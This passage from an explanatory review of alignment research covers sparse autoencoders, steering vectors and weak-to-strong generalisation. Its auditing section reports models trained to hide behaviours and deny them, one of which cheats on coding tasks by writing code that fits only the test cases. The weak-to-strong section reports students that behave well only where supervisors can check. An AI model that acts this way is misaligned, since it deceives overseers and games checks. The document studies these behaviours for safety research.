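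The results were similar for CoLA, a standard set of sentences labelled grammatical or ungrammatical. An SAE feature led the team to suspect that many labels were wrong, and a vote among three language models differed from a quarter of 1,000 labels. The team could find similar mistakes with a linear probe. The SAE feature was considerably more accurate than the probe on the disputed sentences but about equally accurate overall, so it must have been less accurate on the undisputed ones.

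SAEs still have some practical advantage. Kantamneni and Engels found the faults much more easily with SAEs, because public tools already show what each feature responds to. They also suspect that a linear probe would miss an accidental clue that was only the second or third strongest in its dataset.

### DeepMind's test on harmful requests

The DeepMind team had designed autoencoders and released a large public collection of them, so it had reason to hope for a good result. Its task was to detect requests with a harmful purpose, using 4,046 training examples. The out-of-distribution test used 3,850 examples from other sources, including harmful requests disguised in ways absent from the training data and harmless requests that looked alarming, such as one for synonyms of words in a menacing text. The team expected that a probe on a few SAE features would not rely on incidental patterns and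 would therefore classify unfamiliar requests more accurately.

An ordinary linear probe scored an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar requests. The best single SAE feature could not fit even the training data well. A probe on about 20 features fit the training data well and also did well on new requests of the familiar kinds, but it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. The team had predicted the opposite. Further training of the SAEs on conversations closed only about half the gap.

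To test whether the autoencoder had discarded important information, the DeepMind team trained a linear probe on the reconstructed activations. It scored about 0.002 lower than a probe on the original activations for familiar requests and 0.048 lower for unfamiliar ones. With the further-trained SAEs, the gap on unfamiliar requests was 0.039. The lost information made little difference on familiar requests but mattered more on unfamiliar ones, where safety monitoring most depends on it.

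SAEs could not have clearly won this test, because a score of 0.999 leaves almost no room for improvement. SAEs had also helped the baseline. While inspecting SAE features, the team noticed that only the harmless examples in an early version of the data contained questions. It corrected this and other formatting differences before training the final probes. Otherwise, the linear probe might have learned to rely on question marks and done worse on unfamiliar requests.

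The team called its probing results disheartening but not enough on their own to justify a change of direction. It also considered other groups' failures with SAEs on probing, on making models forget dangerous knowledge, and on steering, where the AxBench comparison favoured simpler methods. SAEs had known defects, such as missing concepts and features that fail to respond when they should. They had few successes against proper baselines, most of them on rather contrived tasks. The team argued that if SAEs were a major advance, good uses should have been easier to find.

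The team gave up the hope that a little more work on SAEs would make models easy to understand. It kept SAEs as a tool but speculated that the field had over-invested in them. It admitted that fixable flaws are extremely hard to tell from fundamental ones, and said it might return to SAE research if someone made progress on the core problems. In the meantime, it turned to other work, including comparing models with each other and studying models deliberately trained to deceive.

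### Would a perfect autoencoder have passed?

Several critics doubted that the tests could show what was wrong with SAEs. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, argued that even a flawless dictionary might not help a probe to generalise. He thought the experiments tested a claim about interpretability as a whole, that a classifier does better when it can use only a few understandable concepts. The DeepMind team similarly said that "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model, and that a good dictionary would represent misleading patterns as faithfully as relevant ones.

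A reader of DeepMind's post suggested that the model might have its own concept of harm, close to the one behind the labels but not identical. The reader compared this to a general who can predict his foreign troops' behaviour better by understanding their slightly different idea of honour than by insisting on his own. On this view, a fairer test would be whether SAE features predict what the model does next, such as whether it refuses a request.

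A commenter on the Kantamneni study objected that it used a single layer of the model for every task. An SAE probe performs much worse if the relevant concept isn't clearly represented at that layer, while an ordinary probe can still work by combining many weak signals. The reply was that this was true in principle but would probably make little difference.

These objections weaken the explanation for the SAE's failure more than the practical conclusion. Whatever the cause, someone who has labelled examples of harmful requests and wants a detector should use the linear probe. One reply to Marks, apparently from DeepMind, added that a slightly lower score would have been acceptable, but the size of the gap implied that the SAEs had not found the right concepts.

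Marks had in mind another use, for cases where people know what they are looking for but have no data that isolate it. One of his examples is distinguishing a model that gives the answer it believes from one that gives the answer people expect, which is the problem CCS was meant to solve. A linear probe needs labelled examples of the difference, but a researcher with a good dictionary could in principle pick out the relevant features by their descriptions.

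His team had tried this with a classifier that predicted people's professions partly from their gender. They reduced the bias by removing features related to gender, without using any labels for gender. It later turned out that simply deleting gendered words also worked well. Marks concluded that the task was easier than he had thought, but he still considered the argument sound for harder cases. Another participant doubted that such cases would arise often, since people could put the same effort into collecting better data.

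### Finding concepts nobody has named

The fullest defence of SAEs is *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025). It points out that in the tests SAEs failed, the researcher had already chosen the concept, such as harmful requests to detect or a bridge for the model to talk about. Many other methods can detect a known concept or steer a model towards it. SAEs have done better when the task is to find an unknown concept, such as what a newspaper's most popular headlines have in common.

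The main evidence comes from a method that Movva and colleagues published in 2025 for generating hypotheses. It trains an SAE on numerical representations of many texts, selects the features that best predict an outcome such as clicks, and has a language model describe each one. The descriptions become hypotheses, for example that headlines about protests get more clicks. Movva and colleagues compared the method with the same procedure without an SAE, with asking a language model directly, and with older techniques based on topics or short phrases. The SAE version produced a larger number of statistically significant hypotheses, and raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

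Errors also do less damage when an SAE is used to suggest hypotheses. Once a hypothesis is in words, a researcher can check it by relabeling the headlines without the SAE. A feature that misses half of the headlines about protests may still have suggested the right idea, whereas missing half of all harmful requests would be a serious failure in a monitor.

Related methods have also suggested how models carry out a task. Peng and colleagues cite work by Lindsey and colleagues on a language model writing a rhyming couplet. Before the model began the second line, features were active for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with the end of the first line, which suggested that it had chosen the rhyme in advance. Experiments that altered the model's activations supported this. Few researchers would have thought to train a probe for "rabbit" at that point in the poem.

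Later work has compared some of the discovery results with stronger baselines. Researchers can use SAEs to find unexpected differences between two models. A separate "reader" model with an SAE processes both models' answers to the same prompts, and the researcher looks for features that are active more often for one model than for the other. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi et al., 2026) compared this method with having a language model list the differences between each pair of answers, then group and summarise them. The two methods were about equally good at producing accurate and interesting hypotheses. The method without an SAE usually gave more general descriptions.

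In a comparison of two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the language-model method found that the newer version used tables to organise information, while the SAE method found more vertical bars and hyphens, the characters that make up a table. The SAE method also explicitly identified an increase in mathematical notation, which the language-model method detected only indirectly. In another comparison, only the language-model method detected that additional training had cut the average answer from 496 word fragments to 68.

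Researchers had trained a third model to assume that the user was a woman. Both methods missed this tendency because it rarely showed in the model's answers. Kempf and colleagues think that access to that model's own activations might have revealed it, but they could not test this because the SAE was attached to the reader model.

Auditing exercises come closer to the discoveries that matter most for safety. In a 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues, three of four human teams found a hidden objective that the organisers had trained into a model. SAEs at first looked valuable for this, but Marks later acknowledged that searching the training data by meaning was a good baseline.

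*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) ran a larger test with 56 models. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests, and was further trained to deny it. An AI investigator (Claude Haiku 4.5) could talk to each model and use one additional tool before making ten guesses at the behaviour. It succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts with conversation alone, and in 58.0 per cent with the best tool, which had another model write many pieces of text for the target to continue. SAEs gave "little benefit on any target model type", even though here they read the target's own activations.

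SAEs did help in one case, a model with a hidden bias against AI regulation. The investigator succeeded in 1 of 16 attempts by conversation alone and in 8 of 16 with SAEs, whose features pointed it towards questions about government policy. With each of three other tools, it succeeded in 14 or 15.

Some failures happened because the investigator made poor use of the SAE's output. One model secretly cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that fitted only the test cases. The SAE showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and never found the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable investigators to make better use of such clues. The benchmark therefore measures how well one fairly small model can use SAEs, with features from 50 generic prompts. A patient human expert might learn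 more from SAEs.

### Use and reputation in 2026

Researchers were still using and improving SAEs in late 2026, often as tools for exploring data and models. Economists have taken an interest in them. For example, *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) uses SAE features to turn text into many measurable concepts for statistical testing. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) uses features to compare several models. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) presents a visual tool for examining text classifiers, with a small user study. The Kantamneni team's code is now a software package, *sae probes*, which others can use to run the same tests on new autoencoders.

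The continued use of SAEs is weak evidence that they are useful, since they were already very popular before most of these tests. Their reputation among specialists is harder to establish, but participants in the 2025 discussion had become more modest in their views of SAEs. One compared them to clustering algorithms, which help make partial sense of data but don't find a single correct way to divide it. Marks agreed and said he had always treated them that way. He added that people who had hoped for a complete and accurate list of a model's concepts had good reason to be disappointed.

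The correction was justified for detecting a concept from labelled examples. In two studies, one covering 113 datasets, linear probes took less compute than SAEs and usually performed better, although the studies are not fully independent because Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both. These results don't show that SAEs are useless. The DeepMind team explicitly rejected that conclusion, and its probing test did not measure how useful SAEs are for discovery.

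Whether SAEs are useful for discovery is still unsettled, and the evidence has begun to follow the same pattern as it did for detection. SAEs seemed to have a distinct advantage in comparing models and auditing them until researchers tried language models and better prompts on the same problems. SAEs still outperform the 2025 baselines at generating hypotheses, but the evidence comes from Movva's own team, and the language-model baseline in that comparison may be as easy to improve as the one Kempf and colleagues strengthened. SAEs are also expensive to train, whereas prompting needs no preparation. They are most likely to be worth the expense when a model's behaviour gives no sign of what investigators are looking for, as with the hidden assumption that the user was a woman.

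## Steering vectors: chosen examples and measured reliability

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. SAE features can serve as steering vectors, but deriving a direction from contrasting prompts takes much less compute. Two papers presented this method in 2023 with striking before-and-after examples. Later tests found that steering usually has the intended effect on average, but that the effect varies greatly between inputs and is often the opposite of what was intended.

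### How to compute and add a vector

Suppose a developer wants a chatbot to flatter its users less. She writes pairs of texts that contain the same question, one ending in a flattering answer and the other in a frank one. She runs the model on both and records the activations at one layer. Subtracting the frank list from the flattering list gives a difference for each pair, and the average difference is the steering vector. With three pairs and only two numbers in each list, the sums might be:

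| Pair | Flattering | Frank | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 1) | (1, 2) | (4, −1) |
| 2 | (6, 3) | (3, 2) | (3, 1) |
| 3 | (4, 2) | (2, 2) | (2, 0) |
| Average | | | (3, 0) |

The second number also differs within the first two pairs, but not in a consistent direction, so averaging removes that difference. When the model later answers a user, the developer adds a multiple of the vector to the activations at the same layer, and the remaining layers use the altered list. If the list is (1, 4), a multiplier of 2 changes it to (7, 4), which should make the answer more flattering, while a multiplier of −2 changes it to (−5, 4), which should make the answer franker. The model needs no further training.

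### The examples shown in 2023

In *Activation Addition*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) made a steering vector from a single pair of prompts by subtracting GPT-2-XL's activations for "Hate" from those for "Love". They added this vector to the model's activations while it continued the words "I hate you because". The continuation changed from "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen" to "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

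The team reported that for each vector, it generated three pairs of outputs, with and without steering, and printed the pair it found most compelling. It had already tried various prompts to find vectors that worked. Of 12 vectors that seemed to show a distinct ability, it dropped one because the first three outputs were unusually unimpressive. One of the remaining 11 was meant to move the Eiffel Tower to Rome. In the printed output, people who want to see the tower flock to the Vatican. In the two outputs the team left out, they go to Florence in one and the French Quarter of New Orleans in the other.

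Turner and colleagues also reported some failures. Adding "Love" without subtracting "Hate" still produced insults, and a wedding vector with a multiplier of 100 produced gibberish.

The paper also measured the effects of steering. For each layer where it could add a wedding vector, the team generated 200 continuations of "I went up to my friend and said". At the best layer, over 90 per cent of the continuations contained a wedding-related word, compared with about 2 per cent without steering. The vector hardly affected the model's performance on a test of general knowledge. These are strong results, but the wedding-word result covers only one topic and one prompt.

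A later version of the paper tested whether the love-hate vector could change the sentiment of text based on film reviews. With a model called OPT, the effects were more modest:

| Direction | Success without vector | Success with vector | Disfluency without vector | Disfluency with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative to positive | 0.445 | 0.564 | 9.4 | 21.0 |
| Positive to negative | 0.175 | 0.432 | 9.0 | 24.2 |

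The vector helped change sentiment in both directions but made the text much less fluent. The paper's conclusion claims state-of-the-art results for this task, but two rival methods scored higher at changing sentiment from positive to negative, one of them with far less fluent text.

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over hundreds of pairs. Both texts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question, but one ends with "A" and the other with "B", and one of those letters stands for the behaviour of interest. In the example on the paper's first page, which is about sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), a user suggests eating only dessert at every meal. Llama 2 calls this a great idea when the sycophancy vector is added and recommends a balanced diet when it is subtracted.

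The team tested seven behaviours on 50 new questions each. These are the average probabilities that the 13-billion-parameter model gave to the answer showing the behaviour, for three of the seven:

| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No vector | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility (accepting changes to itself) | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Myopic reward (preferring rewards now) | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
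| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

The first two vectors worked as intended, but adding the sycophancy vector made the model slightly less sycophantic. The same thing happened whether a system prompt (standing instructions to the model) encouraged or discouraged sycophancy. The choice of layer may partly explain this result, because the team used layer 13 for this table and the best layer in this model was usually 14 or 15.

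The sycophancy vector did make free-form answers from the smaller, 7-billion-parameter model more sycophantic on average. GPT-4's average rating of the answers rose from 0.58 to 1.26 on a ten-point scale, so the typical answer was still far from endorsing an all-dessert diet. The printed example used a multiplier of 2, twice the strength used for these averages.

A comment on *Steering Llama 2 with Contrastive Activation Additions*, a forum post about this work, quotes two readers who disagreed about the sycophancy result. One found it very exciting because the vector had reduced sycophancy beyond what Meta's own fine-tuning had achieved. The other asked how anyone knew that fine-tuning could not have done the same. The comment proposed fine-tuning a single layer on the data used to compute the vector, then comparing the results with those from the vector.

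The paper does compare steering vectors with fine-tuning. For three of the seven behaviours, the vector could push a fine-tuned model further in both directions. But Panickssery and colleagues did not optimise the fine-tuning settings, and they acknowledge that better settings could reduce the vector's added effect. They also say that more effort on prompts might produce better results without any vector.

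### Inputs that move the wrong way

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested the multiple-choice method on 40 datasets. For each question, they measured the model's preference for the target answer as the difference between its scores for that answer and the alternative. They did this at seven multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the results, whose slope they called the steerability. If the preference rises from −1 to 3 as the multiplier goes from −1 to 1, the steerability is 2. If the slope is negative, adding the vector makes the target answer less likely.

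Every dataset included questions with negative steerability, meaning that steering shifted the model's answers the wrong way. On several datasets, this happened for almost half of the questions. Earlier papers had reported averages without showing this variation, which Tan and colleagues suggest may have led to over-optimistic claims.

An average can hide the problem. Suppose two vectors are each tested on 100 questions, half with the target answer "A" and half with the target answer "B".

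| Vector | Change when target is "A" | Change when target is "B" | Average change | Wrong-way questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Second | −1 | +3 | +1 | 50 |

The averages are identical, but a developer who relied on the second vector would make the model's behaviour worse on half of the questions. Printed examples can hide both the modest average and the failures. If someone tries the second vector on three random questions and prints the best result, there is a 7 in 8 chance (1 − 0.5³) that it will be a success. If they also leave out any vector that fails on all three, every printed example will be a success. Turner and colleagues selected among repeated outputs for one prompt, not among different questions, but choosing the best of three makes a method look better than it is in the same way.

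Tan and colleagues found a real case of the pattern in the second row. A vector often worked better when the target answer was a particular letter, or when it was "Yes" instead of "No". The corrigibility vector worked better when the target was "B", while a vector for a model's awareness that it is a language model worked better when the target was "A". The training data contained equal numbers of each answer, but the bias remained. Correcting the model's general preference for one letter wouldn't remove it either, because the bias is in how far the vector moves the model from its starting preference.

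The letter and the choice between "Yes" and "No" explained much of the variation between questions on some datasets, but left most of it unexplained on others. In some datasets, including myopic reward, the questions fell into two distinct clusters. Readers of the earlier paper could not have seen this from the average for myopic reward, which rose from 0.49 to 0.66. Steering hardly changed some behaviours. Tan and colleagues could not tell whether this was because the datasets were too small or poor in quality, or because the model had no single direction for those behaviours.

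The study covers only two models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and only multiple-choice questions. A vector that steers multiple-choice answers poorly might work better in ordinary conversation, as the sycophancy vector did.

### Other prompts and other models

A developer would compute a vector with one prompt and then use it with many others. To test whether vectors still work when the prompt changes, Tan and colleagues added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, either in the system prompt or in the user's message. The results of this out-of-distribution test were fairly good. Behaviours that were easy to steer with the original prompt were usually easy to steer with the new ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama 2 and 0.69 for Qwen 1.5, although the effects were weaker on average.

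Vectors also tended to transfer better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts, though this relationship was weak. This pattern is inconvenient for alignment because developers often want a vector for situations where the model would not otherwise behave as they want.

Mostly the same behaviours were easy to steer in both models, with a rank correlation of 0.77 under the original prompt. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability depends mainly on the dataset. They computed separate vectors for each model, so the correlation doesn't show that a vector from one model works in another. Panickssery and colleagues had tested a more limited transfer, applying vectors from the original Llama 2 to the version trained for chat, and much of the effect remained.

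*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compared seven types of prompt, and none was clearly better than the others. All seven had a positive effect on average, but the effect varied greatly between inputs and was often the opposite of the one intended.

Researchers have had more success in predicting which vectors will work. The thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that vectors work better when the activation differences from individual pairs point in similar directions. In the flattery example, all three differences pointed roughly the same way. If they had been (9, 0), (−4, 2) and (4, −2), the average would still have been (3, 0), but the second difference would have pointed in nearly the opposite direction.

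*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that, across several families of models, steering vectors work better when the activations for positive and negative examples are well separated, even after controlling for other likely explanations. Developers could measure this separation to discard a poor vector before deploying it, but they would still need another way to change the behaviour.

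### The cost in general ability

Panickssery and colleagues concluded that their vectors did little to harm the model's general abilities. They tested this with a two-option version of MMLU, a set of exam questions from 57 subjects. Without a vector, the 13-billion-parameter model gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.63. With a vector added or subtracted, that average ranged from 0.57 to 0.65.

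Subtracting the sycophancy vector, as a developer who wanted franker answers would do, lowered the score from 0.63 to 0.58. Guessing scores 0.50, so the model's margin over guessing fell by more than a third, from 0.13 to 0.08. Some of this drop may reflect lower confidence in answers the model still got right, because the score is a probability and not a count of correct answers.

*A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* reports that steering tends to reduce general performance, often substantially. It adds that many papers either don't measure this loss or measure it in ways that understate it, and recommends running small versions of standard benchmarks on the steered model.

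### AxBench and the option of simply asking

A developer who wants a model to mention the Golden Gate Bridge can ask it to in the prompt. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested whether steering is competitive with such simple methods by comparing it with prompting, fine-tuning and SAEs. The comparison used Google's Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts for each of two layers in each model. Methods that needed labelled data used 144 examples per concept, half of which expressed the concept.

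In the steering test, the model answers ten ordinary instructions for each concept while a method tries to work the concept into the answers. A language model then gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 for each of three qualities: whether it includes the concept, whether it relates to the instruction, and whether it is fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 ÷ (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

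An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and an answer rated 0 on any quality scores 0. A steered model that writes fluently about the bridge but ignores the user's question therefore gets no credit. Wu and colleagues chose the strength of each intervention using half of the instructions and scored it on the other half.

Prompting did best, followed by fine-tuning. Difference-in-means vectors, computed like the flattery vector but from unpaired texts, did worse than both. SAEs did worse still, even though the concepts came from descriptions of the SAEs' own features.

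The ranking was different for detecting concepts in text. Difference-in-means was among the best methods, but SAEs were again uncompetitive. A direction can therefore detect a concept well without being especially good for controlling whether the model expresses it.

Prompting had been a weaker baseline in the first steering paper, by Turner and colleagues. In their sentiment test, OPT scored 0.365 at turning negative text positive when prompted, compared with 0.445 with no intervention. OPT was trained to continue text, whereas the Gemma models in *AxBench* had also been trained to follow instructions. Developers whose model already follows instructions need a better reason to intervene in its activations.

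### Better methods and less demanding uses

Wu and colleagues also introduced a better steering method, ReFT-r1. It learns one direction from labelled examples, training that direction both to detect a concept and to make the model produce text containing the concept. It was the only method of its kind that could compete with prompting and fine-tuning. This is evidence that more work can improve steering, although ReFT-r1 is more complicated than subtracting averages.

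SAEs may also have been better than their *AxBench* scores suggested. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) used supervision to choose and label SAE features, and came close to the benchmark's score for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute. The low SAE scores in the original comparison were therefore partly due to poorly chosen features. But fine-tuning had done worse than prompting, and supervised selection removes some of the appeal of a method that learns its features without labels.

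A vector can also be useful when combined with other methods. A system prompt that encouraged corrigibility raised the larger Llama 2 model's average from 0.57 to 0.79, and adding the vector raised it to 0.93. A developer who only needs to shift an average, such as the general tone of a batch of draft advertisements, may accept some failures if people will review the drafts anyway.

Panickssery and colleagues suggest using vectors in red-teaming, where testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Partial reliability could be enough for this, because a vector that brings out unwanted behaviour on 50 of 100 prompts gives testers 50 cases to study, and the other 50 wasted little effort. They also suggest that we might have a stronger guarantee of a model's safety if small changes to its activations fail to trigger bad behaviour. The later reliability results weaken that argument, because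 a vector may fail on a given prompt for reasons as trivial as the letter attached to the answer.

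## Weak-to-strong generalisation: a stand-in for supervising stronger models

Computing a steering vector from pairs of texts and training an assistant on human ratings both require people who can tell the wanted answer from the unwanted one. If a future system writes a million lines of code that its reviewers can't follow, they won't know which of two versions is safer, and training on their ratings may only produce code that looks safe. This problem is hard to study directly, because checking the outcome would require someone who can judge the code. In December 2023 a team at OpenAI proposed a stand-in, in which a small language model replaces the human supervisor and a large one replaces the more capable system.

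### A small model as the supervisor

The set-up comes from Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, whose first author had also been first author of the CCS paper. It has four steps:

1. Fine-tune a small model on half of a dataset, using the correct labels. This model is the weak supervisor.
2. Have the supervisor label the other half. Some of its labels will be wrong.
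3. Fine-tune a large model, the strong student, on the supervisor's labels.
4. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels, to show how well it could have done.

The student might learn to reproduce the supervisor's labels, including the mistakes, much as the human simulator in the chemical plant predicts what an operator would believe. But a large model has already learned a great deal from pretraining, its initial training on huge amounts of text. It may need the labels only to learn which task to do, and could then become more accurate than its supervisor. Burns and colleagues call this outcome weak-to-strong generalisation. They looked for it in models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest.

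### Performance gap recovered

Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor)

The ceiling is the score of the large model trained on correct labels. Suppose the supervisor gets 60 per cent of the test questions right, the student 72 per cent and the ceiling model 80 per cent. The student has gained 12 of a possible 20 points, so PGR is 60 per cent. A student that copies its supervisor perfectly has a PGR of 0, and one that matches the ceiling has 100 per cent.

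The ratio becomes unstable when the supervisor is nearly as good as the ceiling:

| Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 72 | 80 | 60% |
| 60 | 73 | 80 | 65% |
| 78 | 77 | 80 | −50% |
| 78 | 79 | 80 | 50% |
| 78 | 80 | 80 | 100% |

One more point of accuracy adds 5 points of PGR when the gap is 20 points, but 50 when the gap is 2 points. On a test of 1,000 questions, an accuracy near 80 per cent has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the last three rows could plausibly describe the same student on three different tests. EleutherAI, a research group that works with open models, left four datasets out of its PGR results because supervisor, student and ceiling all had near-perfect scores on them.

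A higher PGR does not always mean a better student either. In one experiment, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier with 56.6 per cent accuracy, to supervise two newer vision models. One student reached 60.7 per cent accuracy with a ceiling of 63.7 per cent, and the other reached 64.2 per cent with a ceiling of 74.9 per cent. The first student was less accurate but had the higher PGR, 58 per cent compared with 42 per cent, because its ceiling was much lower.

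### Language tasks, chess and reward modelling

The main experiments covered 22 standard language datasets, chess puzzles, and the human preference data OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models. Students beat their supervisors almost everywhere, but by very different amounts:

| Task | PGR with plain training on weak labels | Effect of the most helpful addition |
|---|---|---|
| Language datasets | Over 20%, and often over 50% for the largest students | Nearly 80% for the largest student with the smallest supervisor |
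| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, over 40% for some small gaps | Higher, especially for large students |
| Reward modelling | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | 10 to 20 points higher |

For chess, the addition was a chain of intermediate models, each labelling data for the next larger one. For reward modelling, it was extra training on the text of the conversations, without people's preference labels. Chains of models helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all on reward modelling, and no method worked in every setting.

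The figure of nearly 80 per cent came from a confidence loss, which lets the student disagree with its supervisor. The student trains towards a mixture of the supervisor's label and its own current answer, rounded to 0 or 1:

target = (1 − α) × (supervisor's label) + α × (student's rounded answer)

Suppose the supervisor gives a statement a 0.3 probability of being true and the student gives it 0.8. Plain training pulls the student's probability down towards 0.3. With α at 0.75, the value used for the largest students, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student's probability rises slightly. On the language datasets, training with this target raised the median PGR from about 25 per cent to nearly 80 per cent for the widest gap between supervisor and student.

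The rounding rule counted exactly half of the examples in each batch as true, which suits data that the researchers had already balanced. The rule made little difference in most cases but helped a lot in a few. Canavan and colleagues later criticised tests of unsupervised methods for a similar dependence on balanced data.

Burns and colleagues also found that too much training on weak labels can reduce the student's accuracy. When the student was much stronger than its supervisor, accuracy often rose and then fell as the student began to learn the supervisor's mistakes. On the language datasets, stopping at the best moment would have added about 15 points to the final PGR, but finding that moment requires knowing the correct labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives a similar warning mathematically, along with limits on the student's accuracy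 based on the supervisor's accuracy and calibration.

The paper's claims about tractability are fairly careful. It calls improving weak-to-strong generalisation tractable and describes its methods as proofs of concept, not methods developers should deploy. It concludes that plain training on human ratings will probably scale poorly to superhuman models. But it also says that rapid experimental progress towards aligning such models is "more tractable than ever", which is true only if progress on the stand-in counts as progress on the real problem.

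### Comparisons with simpler methods

PGR doesn't account for how well the student would do without the supervisor's labels. Suppose the supervisor scores 60, the ceiling is 80, and the student already scores 75 when asked the questions without any training on the labels. If training on them raises its score to 76, PGR is 80 per cent, though the labels added only one point.

Burns and colleagues checked this on seven of the language tasks. For their largest models, a prompt with five correctly labelled examples was often about as good as fine-tuning on correct labels. When the five labels came from the weak supervisor, prompting matched or beat plain fine-tuning on weak labels, though fine-tuning with the confidence loss was generally better. They took this to mean that the largest models' knowledge of many of these tasks is fairly easy to elicit. Prompts with randomly labelled examples would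 be a further comparison, since they closed more than half of the gap in the later work on ICM.

On chess, some students trained by much weaker supervisors did worse than the same model when it was just asked for the best move. Pretraining had included many games by strong players, and training on a poor player's moves apparently made the model worse at using what it had learned from those games.

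EleutherAI repeated the experiment with open models, using one with half a billion parameters to supervise one with eight billion. The basic effect held on all 21 datasets where there was room for it. The group then tried to improve on plain training by having the student relabel its training data, changing the loss, and using probes to filter or replace doubtful labels. None of these helped consistently. The confidence loss did better than plain training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average gain was not statistically significant.

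This replication supports the main finding but gives less support to the claim that simple additions can greatly improve weak-to-strong generalisation. It is consistent with the original result, because OpenAI's own figures also showed little benefit from the confidence loss for models of about these sizes. EleutherAI suggested that plain training may already bring out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks.

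### Mistakes the student can predict

Burns and colleagues listed two main ways the stand-in differs from the real problem, and expected both to make their results look too good. One is how easily the student can imitate its supervisor. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think, because they learn from human writing. Pretraining had not specifically taught the students in these experiments to imitate small language models. After training on the weak labels, the larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than the smaller ones did.

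The kind of mistake a supervisor makes matters as much as the number. Suppose a supervisor labels 1,000 similar questions whose answer is always yes, and gets 300 wrong at random. A student that can't predict the errors does best by answering yes every time, which gets all 1,000 right. If the supervisor instead mislabels the 300 longest questions, the student can learn that pattern and repeat it. Burns and colleagues made artificial labels of both kinds with the same overall accuracy. Students often kept improving throughout training when the errors were random, but quickly learned to repeat the errors when they were on the longest questions.

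They also ran an extreme version, adding a sentence to every question that stated the weak supervisor's answer and asked what the student thought, so the student could imitate the supervisor just by copying a word from the prompt. With plain training, average PGR fell from around 20 per cent on the original tasks to 0.2 per cent. With the confidence loss, it fell from around 80 per cent to 4.6 per cent, although that loss still helped on several tasks. This test probably exaggerates the problem, because a future model would have to work out what its supervisors believe. But it shows that this one difference could remove almost the whole effect.

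Theoretical work has tried to predict which mistakes remain. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) traces the student's shortfall to errors in the overlap between what the supervisor fails to learn and what the student can learn. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) addresses how a student that is 60 per cent accurate can learn from a supervisor that is 70 per cent accurate and reach 75 per cent. It attributes such gains to complementary knowledge, meaning that each model has learned some things the other hasn't. On that account, part of a high PGR comes from knowledge the student took from its supervisor, and two models with the same gaps in knowledge would have less to gain.

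An average also doesn't show where the student makes mistakes. A student that scores 72 has the same PGR whether its 28 errors are spread evenly or concentrated on questions its supervisor could never check. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) looked for the more dangerous pattern, in which a student behaves well on matters its supervisor knows about and badly on those it doesn't. The paper reports finding this pattern consistently and calls it weak-to-strong deception. The term describes where the bad behaviour occurs and need not imply an intention to deceive.

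People will also have to judge situations unlike those they have experienced. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) adds this complication and proposes using several weak supervisors and adjusting each one's weight during training.

### Skills the student has already seen

The other difference, which Burns and colleagues call pretraining leakage, is that the student was probably pretrained on examples of people performing the task well. One of the language datasets consists of simple science questions, and GPT-4's pretraining text almost certainly included similar questions with their answers. No text shows superhuman performance in the same way, so a superhuman skill might be harder to bring out. Leakage may also have affected the improvement on reward modelling, since people or stronger models had written some of the replies used for the extra training.

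The AlexNet experiment was designed to avoid leakage. The two students had learned from unlabelled images alone and still recovered 58 and 42 per cent of the gap. This is good evidence that the effect doesn't depend on having seen the answers. Still, people recognise objects in photographs easily, and the visual features that distinguish a dog from a cat are prominent in the images. The features that distinguish safe code from subtly dangerous code may be much less prominent.

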